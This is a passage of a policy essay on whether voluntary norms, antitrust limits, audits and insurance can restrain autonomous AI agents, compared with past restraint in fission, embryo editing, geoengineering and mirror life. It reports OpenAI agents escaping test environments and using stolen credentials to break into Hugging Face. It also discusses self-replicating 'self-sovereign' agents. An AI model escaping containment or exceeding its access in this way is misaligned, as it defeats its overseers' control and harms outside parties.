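Patents also give the norm some support. The Broad Institute, a research center in Massachusetts, licenses several of the best editing tools, and it told Undark that its written licenses prohibit using them to make heritable changes to people. A company that edited a baby with these tools would break its contract, even in a country where the edit was legal. Nonprofit and government laboratories don't need a written license for their own research, so the ban restrains them less.

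### Startups that want to edit embryos

In August 2025 the entrepreneur Cathy Tie announced Manhattan Project, which according to NPR (2025) was the first company to say publicly that it would try to create gene-edited babies. Tie promised to work "in the light, with transparency". The company, renamed Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 because its founders had fallen out, and Tie started another, Origin Genomics. Stein (2026) reported in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* that by September Origin was testing its technology on cells in New York.

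Viterbi Conversations in Ethics' *Build-A-Baby* reports that another startup, Preventive, whose backers include Sam Altman of OpenAI, has been looking for places to work abroad, including the United Arab Emirates. A third, Bootstrap Bio, has considered testing gene editing on adults in Próspera, an economic zone in Honduras with loose rules on clinical trials. A norm that holds in Boston and London does little to stop a company that can hire a clinic in a country where nobody objects.

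Origin says it will work only in the US and follow the law. But the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* reports that Tie has pointed to state "Right to Try" laws, which give some patients access to unapproved treatments, as a way around the federal restrictions. The center campaigns against heritable editing, so its account is unlikely to favor Tie.

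Three scientific societies called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable human genome editing in May 2025. They repeated the call that November because of what ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) describes as commercial efforts to normalize the practice. *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) made the case again in August 2026, citing a lack of medical need, unproven safety and unresolved ethical problems.

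Other scientists seem to be moving in the opposite direction. A co-inventor of prime editing, a newer and more precise editing tool, advises Preventive. An article reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society describes researchers who privately favor editing embryos but are too timid to say so. If there are many of them, the norm could collapse quickly once a few respected people speak up.

In June 2026 a team led by Dieter Egli of Columbia University reported using a more precise technique to edit human embryos, with no intention of starting a pregnancy. Alexis Komor, a gene-editing researcher in San Diego, told Scientific American that a "gentleman's agreement" had limited such work in American universities and that Egli's team may have broken it. Egli replied that the study had gone through ethical review and shown that the technique could be toxic to embryos. Most of the edited embryos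 also had different genes in different cells, which makes it very hard to check an embryo before implanting it.

Federal funders had no grant to withdraw, because for three decades Congress has barred them from paying for most research that creates or destroys embryos. Egli's funding came from a Czech institute, a New York foundation, a Korean fund and a genetic testing company. The ban was supposed to discourage this research, but it also left the federal government, the largest funder, with no say over how privately funded scientists did it.

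No company has announced a pregnancy, but the startups may still have damaged the norm by making gene-edited babies a business that a respectable scientist can advise. If so, restraint now depends more on the clause in the spending bill, which Congress has to renew every year.

### Dimming the sun

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight into space, most likely by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts is a research group that studies how societies respond to powerful technologies, mainly to learn what might happen with AI. Its *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that solar geoengineering would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and bring the world benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. It concludes that large countries hold back because nobody has shown that the risks are small, and that nobody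 has done so because most climate scientists oppose the research and environmental groups campaign against particular experiments.

For a long time most scientists avoided even writing about solar geoengineering. The Nobel-winning chemist Paul Crutzen broke that taboo with an essay in 2006, and the number of papers rose more than twentyfold in two years, by AI Impacts' count. Resistance to outdoor tests lasted longer. In 2021 Harvard researchers wanted to fly a balloon over northern Sweden to test equipment, without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, objected along with environmental groups. The researchers called off the flight, though no law required them to, and abandoned the project in 2024.

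Norms restrained startups less than they restrained scientists. In 2022 the founder of Make Sunsets released balloons carrying a little sulfur dioxide over Mexico without asking anyone, and the company now sells "cooling credits" to pay for more launches. Mexico said it would ban such experiments. In the US a company mostly has to report its launches, although the Environmental Protection Agency demanded information from Make Sunsets in April 2025. The amounts released were far too small to affect the climate, and nobody would have noticed the releases if the company hadn't advertised them.

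Stardust, an Israeli-American company, is a more serious challenge to the norm. It raised $60 million in October 2025 to develop its own reflective particles, and says it will use them only if governments hire it. A British government research agency agreed in 2025 to fund small outdoor experiments, so the norm is losing support among public funders too. Tennessee and Florida have banned geoengineering. Investors and legislators are starting to decide questions that scientists used to settle largely among themselves.

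### Mirror life

The newest norm is against building mirror bacteria, which don't exist yet. Many molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and all known life uses the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such a bacterium might escape the immune defenses of people, animals and plants, and might have few natural predators. They asked researchers not to build one and funders not to pay for the attempt, unless new evidence showed that it would be safe.

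Some of the scientists who gave the warning had been working toward a mirror cell themselves. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, gave up her own project, as Berg had, and that makes a warning more believable. The scientists wanted research on individual mirror molecules to continue, because some could make useful drugs, so most people in the field lost very little.

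Scientists already disagree about how far the norm should extend. At meetings in 2025, they argued over whether anyone should build a mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the machine that makes a cell's proteins. It would help chemists produce mirror drugs, but it would also be a big step toward a mirror bacterium. The norm against making the bacterium itself has not been tested, because nobody has been able to make one. "Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" estimated in 2024 that the ability to do so was at least a decade away.

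### Were any of these technologies worth much?

Skeptics explain this restraint by saying that people gave up technologies they didn't need. Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, argues that a technology is easy to restrain when something else works about as well. Drago's *Technocalvinism* quotes this argument at length to rebut it. By Mechanize's reasoning, countries could turn down nuclear power because they had coal and gas, but many built nuclear weapons because they had no comparable alternative. Mechanize compares autonomous agents to the weapons because it expects agents to be far more useful than tools. It promotes this view to the engineers it wants to hire, but that doesn't make the view wrong.

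Many of the usual examples of restraint look weak. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas lists many delayed and abandoned technologies and thinks people underestimate how often restraint happens. One of his examples is the electric car, which he says lost out in the early 1900s because drivers thought gasoline cars were more masculine. Poor batteries probably mattered more. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists airships among the cases not yet investigated, but competition from airplanes would be enough to explain why they were abandoned.

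AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* counts a technology only if somebody could have expected to gain a lot from it and held back because of harm to others. The group has studied geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Its *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that challenge trials might have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. The group thinks Pfizer might not have survived as a company if it had run one in defiance of medical ethics. But regulators and ethics boards enforce the rules on both challenge trials and nuclear power, so neither is a good example of a norm working without law.

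AI Impacts also admits that it doesn't know who could have made money from these technologies, and calls this the biggest reason to doubt its own cases. Suppose a company spent $10 billion a year on geoengineering and produced $1 trillion a year in benefits. If it could collect only half a percent of that from the people it helped, it would receive $5 billion and lose $5 billion a year, which would be enough to stop it without a norm.

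Embryo editing fits the skeptics' argument too. Couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can usually have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one. A 2019 analysis cited by Undark found that fewer than a dozen US births a year involve parents certain to pass such a disease to every embryo. Max Berry, a biologist who co-founded Nucleostream, told a 2025 meeting in Berkeley that heritable editing is useful only for enhancement, such as making babies taller or smarter. Scientists doubt that editing could raise intelligence much, because it depends on a great many genes. If they are wrong, the norm against embryo editing will face much more pressure than it has so far.

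Human cloning is a better example for the defenders. Karpf, in *The myth of technological inevitability*, recalls that *WIRED* magazine kept telling readers around 2000 to get used to human cloning. In a 1997 essay there, Nathan Myhrvold, then Microsoft's chief technology officer, called fear of clones a form of racism. Nobody has convincingly shown that they cloned a person, though the US has never passed a federal ban. But few people seem to want a clone, so even this case doesn't prove much about a product with millions of customers.

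Scientists restrained the most valuable technologies on the list for the shortest time. Gene splicing had no substitute, and biologists resumed the postponed experiments under safety rules. Fission had no substitute either, and the physicists who had kept it secret went on to build the bomb.

Drago replies that people can create the substitute. Governments and investors funded solar and wind power for years before it could compete with coal, and now it can. He wants similar early funding for AI that makes workers more productive, before AI that replaces them takes over the market. He also objects that Mechanize's theory can't be disproved, because its defenders can say that any technology people gave up never mattered. Both points are reasonable, but they support spending money on better tools more than they support expecting anyone to turn down a profitable agent out of principle.

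### What helped a norm to hold

| Norm | Who could break it | How others would find out | What stood behind it | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission papers, 1939 | A few laboratories | The results would appear in print | Persuasion only | A few weeks |
| Fission papers, 1940 | American laboratories | Journals sent papers to a committee first | Journals and the war | Until the government took over |
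| Recombinant DNA | Any good biology laboratory | Mostly when somebody tried to publish | Other scientists' opinion, then NIH grants | Seven months, then safety rules |
| Bird flu experiments | A few secure laboratories | Papers and reports to funders | Public funders and journals | One year |
| Gene-edited babies | Skilled embryo laboratories and clinics | A birth, if anybody disclosed it | Journals, patent licenses and many national laws | Since 2015, with one known breach, and weaker since 2025 |
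| Outdoor geoengineering tests | Anyone with a balloon, for a small test | Satellites for a large release, perhaps nothing for a small one | Scarce funding, protests and a few recent state laws | Decades for large tests, but startups have broken it for small ones |
| Mirror bacteria | Nobody yet | Papers and grant applications | Funders and other scientists | Since December 2024, almost untested |

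The two attempts to keep fission research secret are the closest to a fair comparison, because they involved many of the same people and the same science. In 1939 Szilard needed every laboratory to cooperate, so one refusal was enough to ruin the plan. In 1940 Breit needed only the cooperation of journal editors, who could refuse to print a paper whether or not its author agreed. Norms seem to last longer when someone can withhold something a defector needs, such as publication, a grant or a patent license. The fall of France also changed many physicists' minds, so the editors' power doesn't fully explain why the second attempt succeeded.

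Norms also work better when people lose little by following them. Breit promised physicists that they would get credit for their discoveries later. Berg asked for only a short pause, and the mirror-life scientists left most of the field unrestricted. Szilard suggested extra pay for young physicists who weren't yet established, since they would lose most by not publishing. His idea deserves more attention than it gets, because if following a norm ruins careers, most of the people who follow it will be those who have already had a career.

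A breach is harder to excuse when the norm is clear. Nobody could dispute that He Jiankui had produced a gene-edited child. The Columbia experiment was much easier to defend, because scientists had never fully agreed whether the norm covered embryos that would not become babies.

Timing also matters. Scientists warned about mirror life before anyone had customers, employees or investors who depended on it. Opposition to gene editing and geoengineering also came early, but it relied heavily on universities, journals and research funders. A privately funded startup doesn't need a grant and may care more about attention than about professors' approval; Make Sunsets, for example, used its breach of the geoengineering norm as advertising.

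Finally, the people who could do the work have to keep believing that it is dangerous. Biologists rightly relaxed their rules when gene splicing turned out to be fairly safe. Fear can also grow after an accident. AI Impacts notes that opponents of nuclear power and challenge trials still cite disasters and scandals from decades ago, though it can't tell how much of the opposition those events caused.

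### Do AI agents meet these conditions?

Only a handful of companies can train the most capable models, but far more people can turn an existing model into an agent, as the volunteers behind OpenClaw and the developer of the Automaton did. Supporters of a tool-only norm would therefore have to persuade a group more like the world's software engineers than the world's flu laboratories.

No journal or public funder has much leverage over AI companies, which pay for their own research and can sell an agent without publishing anything about it. The closest equivalent to Breit's editors would be the companies that supply models, cloud computing and payments. A model developer could copy the Broad Institute and write into its contracts that customers may not run its model as an autonomous agent. It could check compliance if it hosts the model, because it would process every request. With an open-weight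 model, it would first have to find the offender. The larger difficulty is that the companies best placed to refuse service are selling agents themselves, whereas the *Physical Review* had no stake in building a bomb.

The line between tool and agent is also blurry. Many AI products can be either, depending on their settings, whereas a gene-edited child is either born or not. Outsiders may see no sign of a breach of the norm inside a company. AI Impacts similarly points out that a half-built nuclear reactor is easy to recognize, but a data center training an AI looks much like one updating a search engine.

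The norm also comes late, and AI Impacts doubts that a taboo like the one that held back geoengineering research would work in a field where so many people have already invested their careers. Maas adds that past restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to build and earned nothing along the way. Agents earn money at every stage, and a developer that sells them keeps much of it, whereas a company that cooled the planet would share the benefit with everyone. Whatever it has pledged, an agent developer would give up far more by holding back than Berg or Adamala did.

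Belief in the danger is probably the condition that agents come closest to meeting. Many AI researchers and executives say they are worried, and they can cite a real incident, the attack on Hugging Face. But Fouchier and Kawaoka resumed their work after a year even though everyone agreed the virus was deadly. A norm against agents might also have to work better than any of these did. He Jiankui's breach was limited to three children, but AI Impacts points out that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world.

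A narrower norm, against agents that earn the money to fund themselves and copy themselves onto new servers, would be more likely to succeed, though it would cover almost none of the agents now on sale. Few businesses depend on such agents, and most developers would give up very little by agreeing not to build them, which would make the norm more like the one against mirror bacteria. Server and payment companies could also refuse to deal with these agents, as journals once refused to print papers on fission.

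## Will AI developers and engineers abstain on their own?

Many people who build AI say they worry about autonomous agents, but no company that trains the most capable models has stopped building agents. The clearest calls for abstention have come from researchers, and even they ask for less than the tool-only norm would require.

### Leaving the top level unbuilt

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, rank AI systems by how much the model controls. At the first level, a program displays what the model writes. At the second, the model picks between steps a programmer laid out, and at the third, it chooses which function to run. A fourth-level system also decides what to do next and when to stop, but people wrote every function it can use. A fifth-level system writes new code and runs it. Mitchell and colleagues call this fully autonomous,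 and it is the only level they think developers should not build.

Their main reason is that people lose the ability to stop such a system. A developer who writes an agent's functions can leave out any that would let it contact strangers, but an agent that writes its own code might find another way to contact them. OpenAI's agents did roughly this in July 2026. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the agents found a previously unknown flaw that let them onto the internet, then used stolen credentials to break into the systems of Hugging Face, where all four authors worked when they wrote the paper.

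The paper also considers how 14 values fare as users give up control. Efficiency could rise or fall, since a more autonomous agent saves more work when it is right but its mistakes take more work to fix. The risks to privacy, security and safety mostly grow. The paper finds "no clear benefit" in full autonomy, but it doesn't measure any of these effects. Customers evidently see a benefit, since many of the agents they use work by writing and running code.

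The paper's historical example is a false alarm from 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. People found the mistake by comparing different warning systems. This is a good argument for keeping a person in charge of anything irreversible, but it applies less to an agent that fixes bugs in a test copy of a website.

The proposed line is also hard to apply. The text defines full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", but the table of levels omits that condition. Claude Code would therefore be fully autonomous according to the table, even if its user approved every command. An agent in a sealed test environment would not meet the text's definition, at least until it got out. The electricity customer's agent could stay at the fourth level if it used only ready-made functions for comparing tariffs and signing contracts,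 so the proposal would allow it.

Hugging Face's own products don't clearly follow the rule either. The company publishes smolagents, a free library for building agents that act by writing and running code. The library limits what that code can do, but developers can loosen the limits.

The paper records one case of restraint. In early 2025, technology companies held back from selling agents that could buy things on their own, because the agents might drain customers' bank accounts. But a year later, the Automaton was designed to pay for its own servers.

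### What the cautious developers build

Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, comes closest to practicing the tool-only norm. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit that is developing "Scientist AI", a system meant to understand the world rather than act in it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a mathematical framework for a system that makes honest predictions without pursuing goals of its own. One planned use is to estimate whether another AI agent's next action would do harm and block it if the risk is too high, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). That would make other companies' agents safer to sell, so even this project could help agents spread. LawZero began with about 15 staff and $30 million, which Bengio expected to last about 18 months. A Gates Foundation grant later brought its funding above $35 million. The median OpenAI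 researcher uses about $600,000 worth of agents a year, so that funding would cover a year of such use for fewer than 60 people.

Microsoft wants to keep agents but limit what they do. In September 2026 it published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models (*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, THE Journal, 2026). The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. The last requirement addresses what went wrong in the attack on Hugging Face. But an agent whose instructions allowed it could still sign a two-year electricity contract without asking and comply with the code.

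Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and plans to start with a revised version in 2027. Its marketing, however, has promoted autonomy. Mitchell and colleagues complained that companies used the word "agent" even for systems that answer a single prompt, and cited a Microsoft announcement of "new autonomous agents" as an example. Companies have exaggerated their products' autonomy because it helps sell them, but they would have a reason to understate it if the norm became widely accepted.

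Anthropic's promises have become more conditional. In February 2026 it stopped committing to delay research it considered dangerous if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to the law firm Cravath (2026). *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports that in June it offered to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Meanwhile, it sells Claude Code with a setting that approves every action automatically.

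### Engineers with no license to lose

If companies won't abstain, their engineers could refuse to build agents. Members of older professions sometimes refuse work, and the law can back their refusal. A civil engineer who thinks a bridge is unsafe can decline to put her seal on the plans, and the client has to find another licensed engineer who will. An engineer who signs carelessly can lose her license. After walkways in a Kansas City hotel collapsed in 1981 and killed 114 people, Missouri revoked the licenses of two engineers responsible for the design.

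Doctors have occasionally stopped a government from acting by refusing to take part. The American Medical Association's code of ethics tells doctors not to participate in executions, and in 2006 two anesthesiologists pulled out of one in California at the last minute. Their refusal worked because a judge had limited who could replace them. The state couldn't find anyone who met the judge's conditions, so it called off the execution. It has carried out none since, though lawsuits and a governor's moratorium had a lot to do with that.

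AI companies can hire unlicensed engineers to build agents. Most software engineers have no license, and few have wanted one. The organization that runs US engineering licensing exams introduced one for software in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, can expel members who violate its code of ethics, which includes a duty to avoid harm, but they can keep their jobs and go on building agents. Conferences can reject papers on ethical grounds, but this matters little to a company selling agents, though it matters a great deal to a graduate student.

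Employers can enforce much more. A bank can block its programmers from switching an agent to full auto-approval and fire anyone who gets around the block. An AI developer could impose the same rule on its own staff, but it would lose the work its agents now do, and it makes money by selling agents to everyone else. Employees who want it to abstain have to pressure it themselves.

Employee protests have sometimes succeeded. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in 2025.

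A dispute in early 2026 was less encouraging. Anthropic gave up business on principle when it refused to let the US military use its technology for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labeled the company a "supply chain risk". TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand workers at the two companies urged their employers to resist the same pressure. The military was looking for another supplier, and both companies were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected.

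Engineers may also be losing their leverage. Nolan reports that in June 2026 Anthropic published research showing that its Claude models wrote the large majority of the code it added to its own software. Engineers who refuse to build agents will hurt an employer less if agents can do more of the building.

### A letter addressed to Washington

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, employees of several leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that day, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Nearly a quarter of them (267) withheld their names, perhaps out of fear for their careers, even though Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed.

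None of the signatories promised to stop building anything, and the letter asked no company to slow down. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems design their successors. The reason given was that companies and countries are under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", according to the text in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted to be able to have a pause later but didn't want one now.

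The letter is good evidence that people inside these companies are worried. It is also evidence against relying on them to abstain, because more than a thousand of the people best placed to abstain asked someone else to make abstaining possible.

The government didn't want the job of slowing AI development. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". On September 4, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws sent the request back to the companies in a letter calling on the leading developers to work together on pacing development (New York State Assembly website, 2026).

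### One careless developer is enough

Competition explains much of this reluctance, but abstention could fail even if nobody cared about beating a rival. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg argue in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) that when any one of several people can take an action that affects everybody, the one who most underestimates the danger decides for all of them.

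Suppose five developers can each release an agent that would do more harm than good. They all want to do the right thing, but each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that the agent is safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one releases the agent. With 20 developers, that chance rises to 88%.

Bostrom and his colleagues suggest that people in this position defer to the group. If the five developers agreed to release the agent only when at least three of them thought it was safe, the chance of a wrong release would fall below 1%. The improvement would be smaller if the developers tended to make the same mistakes, as they might if they all relied on the same safety tests.

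The curse is worst for an agent that could spread by itself. Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, warned in an essay cited by Axios about "self-sovereign" agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. A single release could be enough to cause this. With an ordinary office agent, a careless developer with 2% of the market probably causes only a small share of the accidents, so the other developers' restraint keeps most of its benefit.

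### An agreement to hold back may be illegal

Before the five developers could vote, they would have to agree to obey the result, and US antitrust law might forbid that. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. As Felstead explains, courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms, but they condemn a few kinds without considering the reasons for them, including agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. Felstead is writing about a joint pause in AI development, but a promise by rivals to sell only tools would carry a similar risk, because they would be agreeing to withhold a product that customers want.

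Safety may not be a valid defense under antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers once had an ethics rule that barred its members from competing on price, and it argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that defense in 1978. The same precedent could apply to a society of software engineers that told its members not to build agents. A rule that agents must ask before spending money would probably be easier to defend, since companies could still compete to sell the best agent.

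The terms that would make developers' promises to pause more believable also make them legally riskier. Felstead considers a scheme in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a safety test, and its rivals stop work on similar models. The legal risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to stop, but then the others can't count on it to do so. A contract with inspections and penalties would be more dependable, but a plaintiff could use it as evidence in court. Each company could instead hire the same outside auditor to run the tests and order the pauses. Felstead thinks this is easier to defend but still risky, because one company's failed test would keep another company's product off the market.

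On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate on slowing down, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued all four companies. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they argue that a slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent subscribers nationwide. Companies don't break the antitrust law at issue merely by copying each other, so the plaintiffs will have to show that the leaders' public statements amounted to an agreement.

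A successful antitrust plaintiff collects three times the loss. If a court found that a slowdown had cost ten million subscribers $2 a month each, the loss after a year would be $240 million and the companies would owe $720 million.

Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that the companies needn't wait for one. Senators had already tried to add a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies to the annual defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). But Josh Hawley, who wants to make developers liable for their agents, said "there is no world" in which he would support an exemption (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The Trump administration called the companies' request for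 a broad exemption "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

The suspicion is reasonable, because four companies that agreed to stop improving their products could save a lot of money on computing whether or not the agreement made anyone safer.

In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a small collection of expert opinions gathered by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, most contributors opposed an antitrust exemption but wanted clearer guidance. Several mentioned business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. Such a letter would reassure companies about federal prosecutors, but it wouldn't stop their customers or a state attorney general from suing. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust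 Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. His argument is more plausible for sharing test results than for agreeing not to sell agents.

A company that holds back alone needs no waiver. Altman said the attack on Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Fortune reported that OpenAI paused training again in late September after its agents escaped another test environment. Despite the pauses, its agents finished a much larger share of their research tasks in October than in March.

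## Are these routes licensing in disguise?

A company can pause its own work without anyone's consent, but most of the other routes give an outsider, such as a judge, an insurer or an auditor, some influence over what a developer builds. People who reject central licensing will want to know when that influence amounts to a license.

A license has four features. A developer needs permission before it acts, somebody can refuse that permission, acting without it brings a penalty, and the developer can't switch to a different rule-maker. A US nuclear plant operates under this kind of license. The MONITOR Act, a bill from Senator Adam Schiff, would create one for AI. Hashim and colleagues describe the bill as a full licensing regime that would require approval before anyone releases an advanced model.

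The rule-maker doesn't have to be a government. A private body that developers can't avoid could stop them just as effectively.

| Route | Permission needed first? | Can anyone refuse? | Penalty for going without? | Unavoidable rule-maker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plant license | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary liability | No | No, though a judge can order a defendant to stop | No, only damages for harm | Yes, the courts |
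| Voluntary insurance | No | Insurers can refuse cover, but not the activity | No | No |
| Compulsory insurance, many insurers | Yes, a policy | Only if every insurer refuses | Yes | Partly, since the law sets the minimum cover |
| Compulsory insurance, one insurer | Yes, a policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Voluntary certificate that helps in court | No | Certifiers can refuse only the certificate | No, but a weaker defense | No |
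| Compulsory IVO audit | No | The government can suspend a model in an emergency | Yes | Yes |
| Professional norm | No | No | Only disapproval | No |

Ordinary liability is not a license, because no one needs a court's permission before acting, even though no one can opt out of the courts. The closest a court comes to refusing permission is an order like the one California is seeking against OpenAI, and the state must prove its case to get it.

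A professional norm formally has none of the marks of licensing, but the physicists' norm of 1940 had nearly all of them in practice. No American journal would print a fission paper that Breit's committee held back. If the few companies that supply models, computing and payments all refused to serve autonomous agents, a developer of such agents would be in much the same position as those physicists.

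### When a certificate stops being optional

Connecticut's pilot program for IVOs, the private bodies that certify AI developers, is due to start in July 2027. A company that skips certification will lose only some help in court. An Ohio bill would give certificates much more force, according to CSIS. If someone sued a certified developer over a kind of harm the IVO had checked for, the court would presume that the developer wasn't liable. The victim could overcome this presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that the developer had committed intentional misconduct, misled the IVO or concealed a serious danger discovered later.

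The value of such a certificate depends on how much a developer would have to pay without it. The firm with $2 billion in assets could do without one, because it expects to pay only $20 million a year for disasters, less than the extra $40 million its agent earns. But if punitive damages for near misses raised the expected payments to $100 million, the firm would lose money by selling the agent uncertified. The IVO would then have a veto, even though its certificate was legally voluntary.

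### An audit that can't block a release

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers hire an IVO, but they wouldn't need its approval to release a model. Only the Secretary of Commerce could block a release, and only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing. A developer that ignored the order could be fined up to $10 million a day.

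Under these rules in the FRONTIER Act, a developer could carry on if officials did nothing, whereas a licensing requirement would make it wait. A slow or understaffed agency would therefore hold up very little. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, also praises the bill for licensing IVOs instead of writing detailed technical standards into law.

But a central authority would still decide who may be an IVO and set the minimum requirements for a developer's safety plan. If every IVO turned down the same developer, perhaps because none wanted to be blamed for its next accident, the developer could owe up to $1 million a day for not having one. The bill is very different from the MONITOR Act, but it is closer to licensing than its supporters tend to admit.

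### Drivers, doctors and reactors

Compulsory insurance is the hardest route to classify because so much depends on who sells the insurance.

Nearly every US state makes drivers carry liability insurance, so a policy works partly like a permit. But a driver rejected by one company can try another, and insurers mostly respond to a bad record by charging more. Some states also accept a bond or a cash deposit instead of insurance.

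The law can make insurers cover drivers they would otherwise refuse. FindLaw's summary of a 1951 Supreme Court case describes how California divided these drivers among all its car insurers so that they could keep their driver's licenses. Insurers could charge them more and limit their cover to between $5,000 and $10,000. The scheme still excluded "uninsurable risks", so it weakened but did not remove insurers' veto over who could drive. Duties to accept drivers are also widespread in Europe, according to the Max Planck Encyclopedia of European Private Law's *Compulsory Insurance*. Denmark extends the duty to dog insurers if the owner accepts the standard terms.

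Most US states don't require doctors to have malpractice insurance, but many hospitals do. A doctor whom no insurer will cover may therefore have nowhere to operate, even if no law forbids them to practice. Oregon requires most lawyers in private practice to buy their basic malpractice cover from a single fund run by the state bar. The fund accepts all of them at much the same price, so it can't use its monopoly to keep lawyers out of practice, but they also save little money by being careful.

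A reactor owner needs both a government license and insurance, and the lack of either can stop a plant. Trout notes that before 1957, licenses were available but affordable insurance was not, so most utilities stayed out of nuclear power. American Nuclear Insurers now has a monopoly on some of the insurance the law requires.

Drivers and doctors also need government licenses, so none of these examples shows that insurers can replace a licensing authority. Workers' compensation is a better precedent because nearly every US employer must insure its workers against injury, but nobody needs a special license to hire people.

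The insurer Trout wants for frontier AI is more like the reactor insurers than the car insurers. A developer would need about $2 billion of cover, couldn't get it from an insurer it owned, and would almost certainly have only one seller to buy from. If that seller refused, the developer could not legally continue. The scheme therefore has all four marks of a license, even if no official ever examines a model.

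Trout doesn't want the scheme to stop AI development, and says halting it for lack of insurance would be a "pyrrhic victory". The government could force insurers to offer cover through a joint pool. But somebody would then have to decide whether the pool must accept every developer, even one its own experts considered reckless.

### When insurers walk away

Insurers might stop an activity even if no law requires insurance. CSIS argues that many, possibly most, American companies are in practice barred from doing anything they can't insure. Business customers routinely refuse to deal with suppliers who can't prove they have the right cover. A small company whose policy excluded AI might therefore have to give up its agents or lose its biggest client.

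The main example in the CSIS paper is from 2012, when the US and its European allies cut off insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil. Nearly all major oil ports turn away uninsured tankers, so shipowners stopped carrying the oil, and Iran's exports plummeted without a naval blockade.

In that case, though, governments had decided to stop the oil and used the insurers to do it. This ought to worry opponents of central control more than an ordinary withdrawal would. If developers couldn't work without insurance, a government could stop one of them by pressuring its insurer, without passing a law against agents.

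The evidence that insurers are already prohibiting AI is weaker. CSIS reproduces a chart of 14 AI risks and eight types of corporate insurance, in which insurers exclude 90 of the 112 combinations. But many of those exclusions would apply to any technology. A policy against hacking, for example, was never meant to pay for discriminatory hiring.

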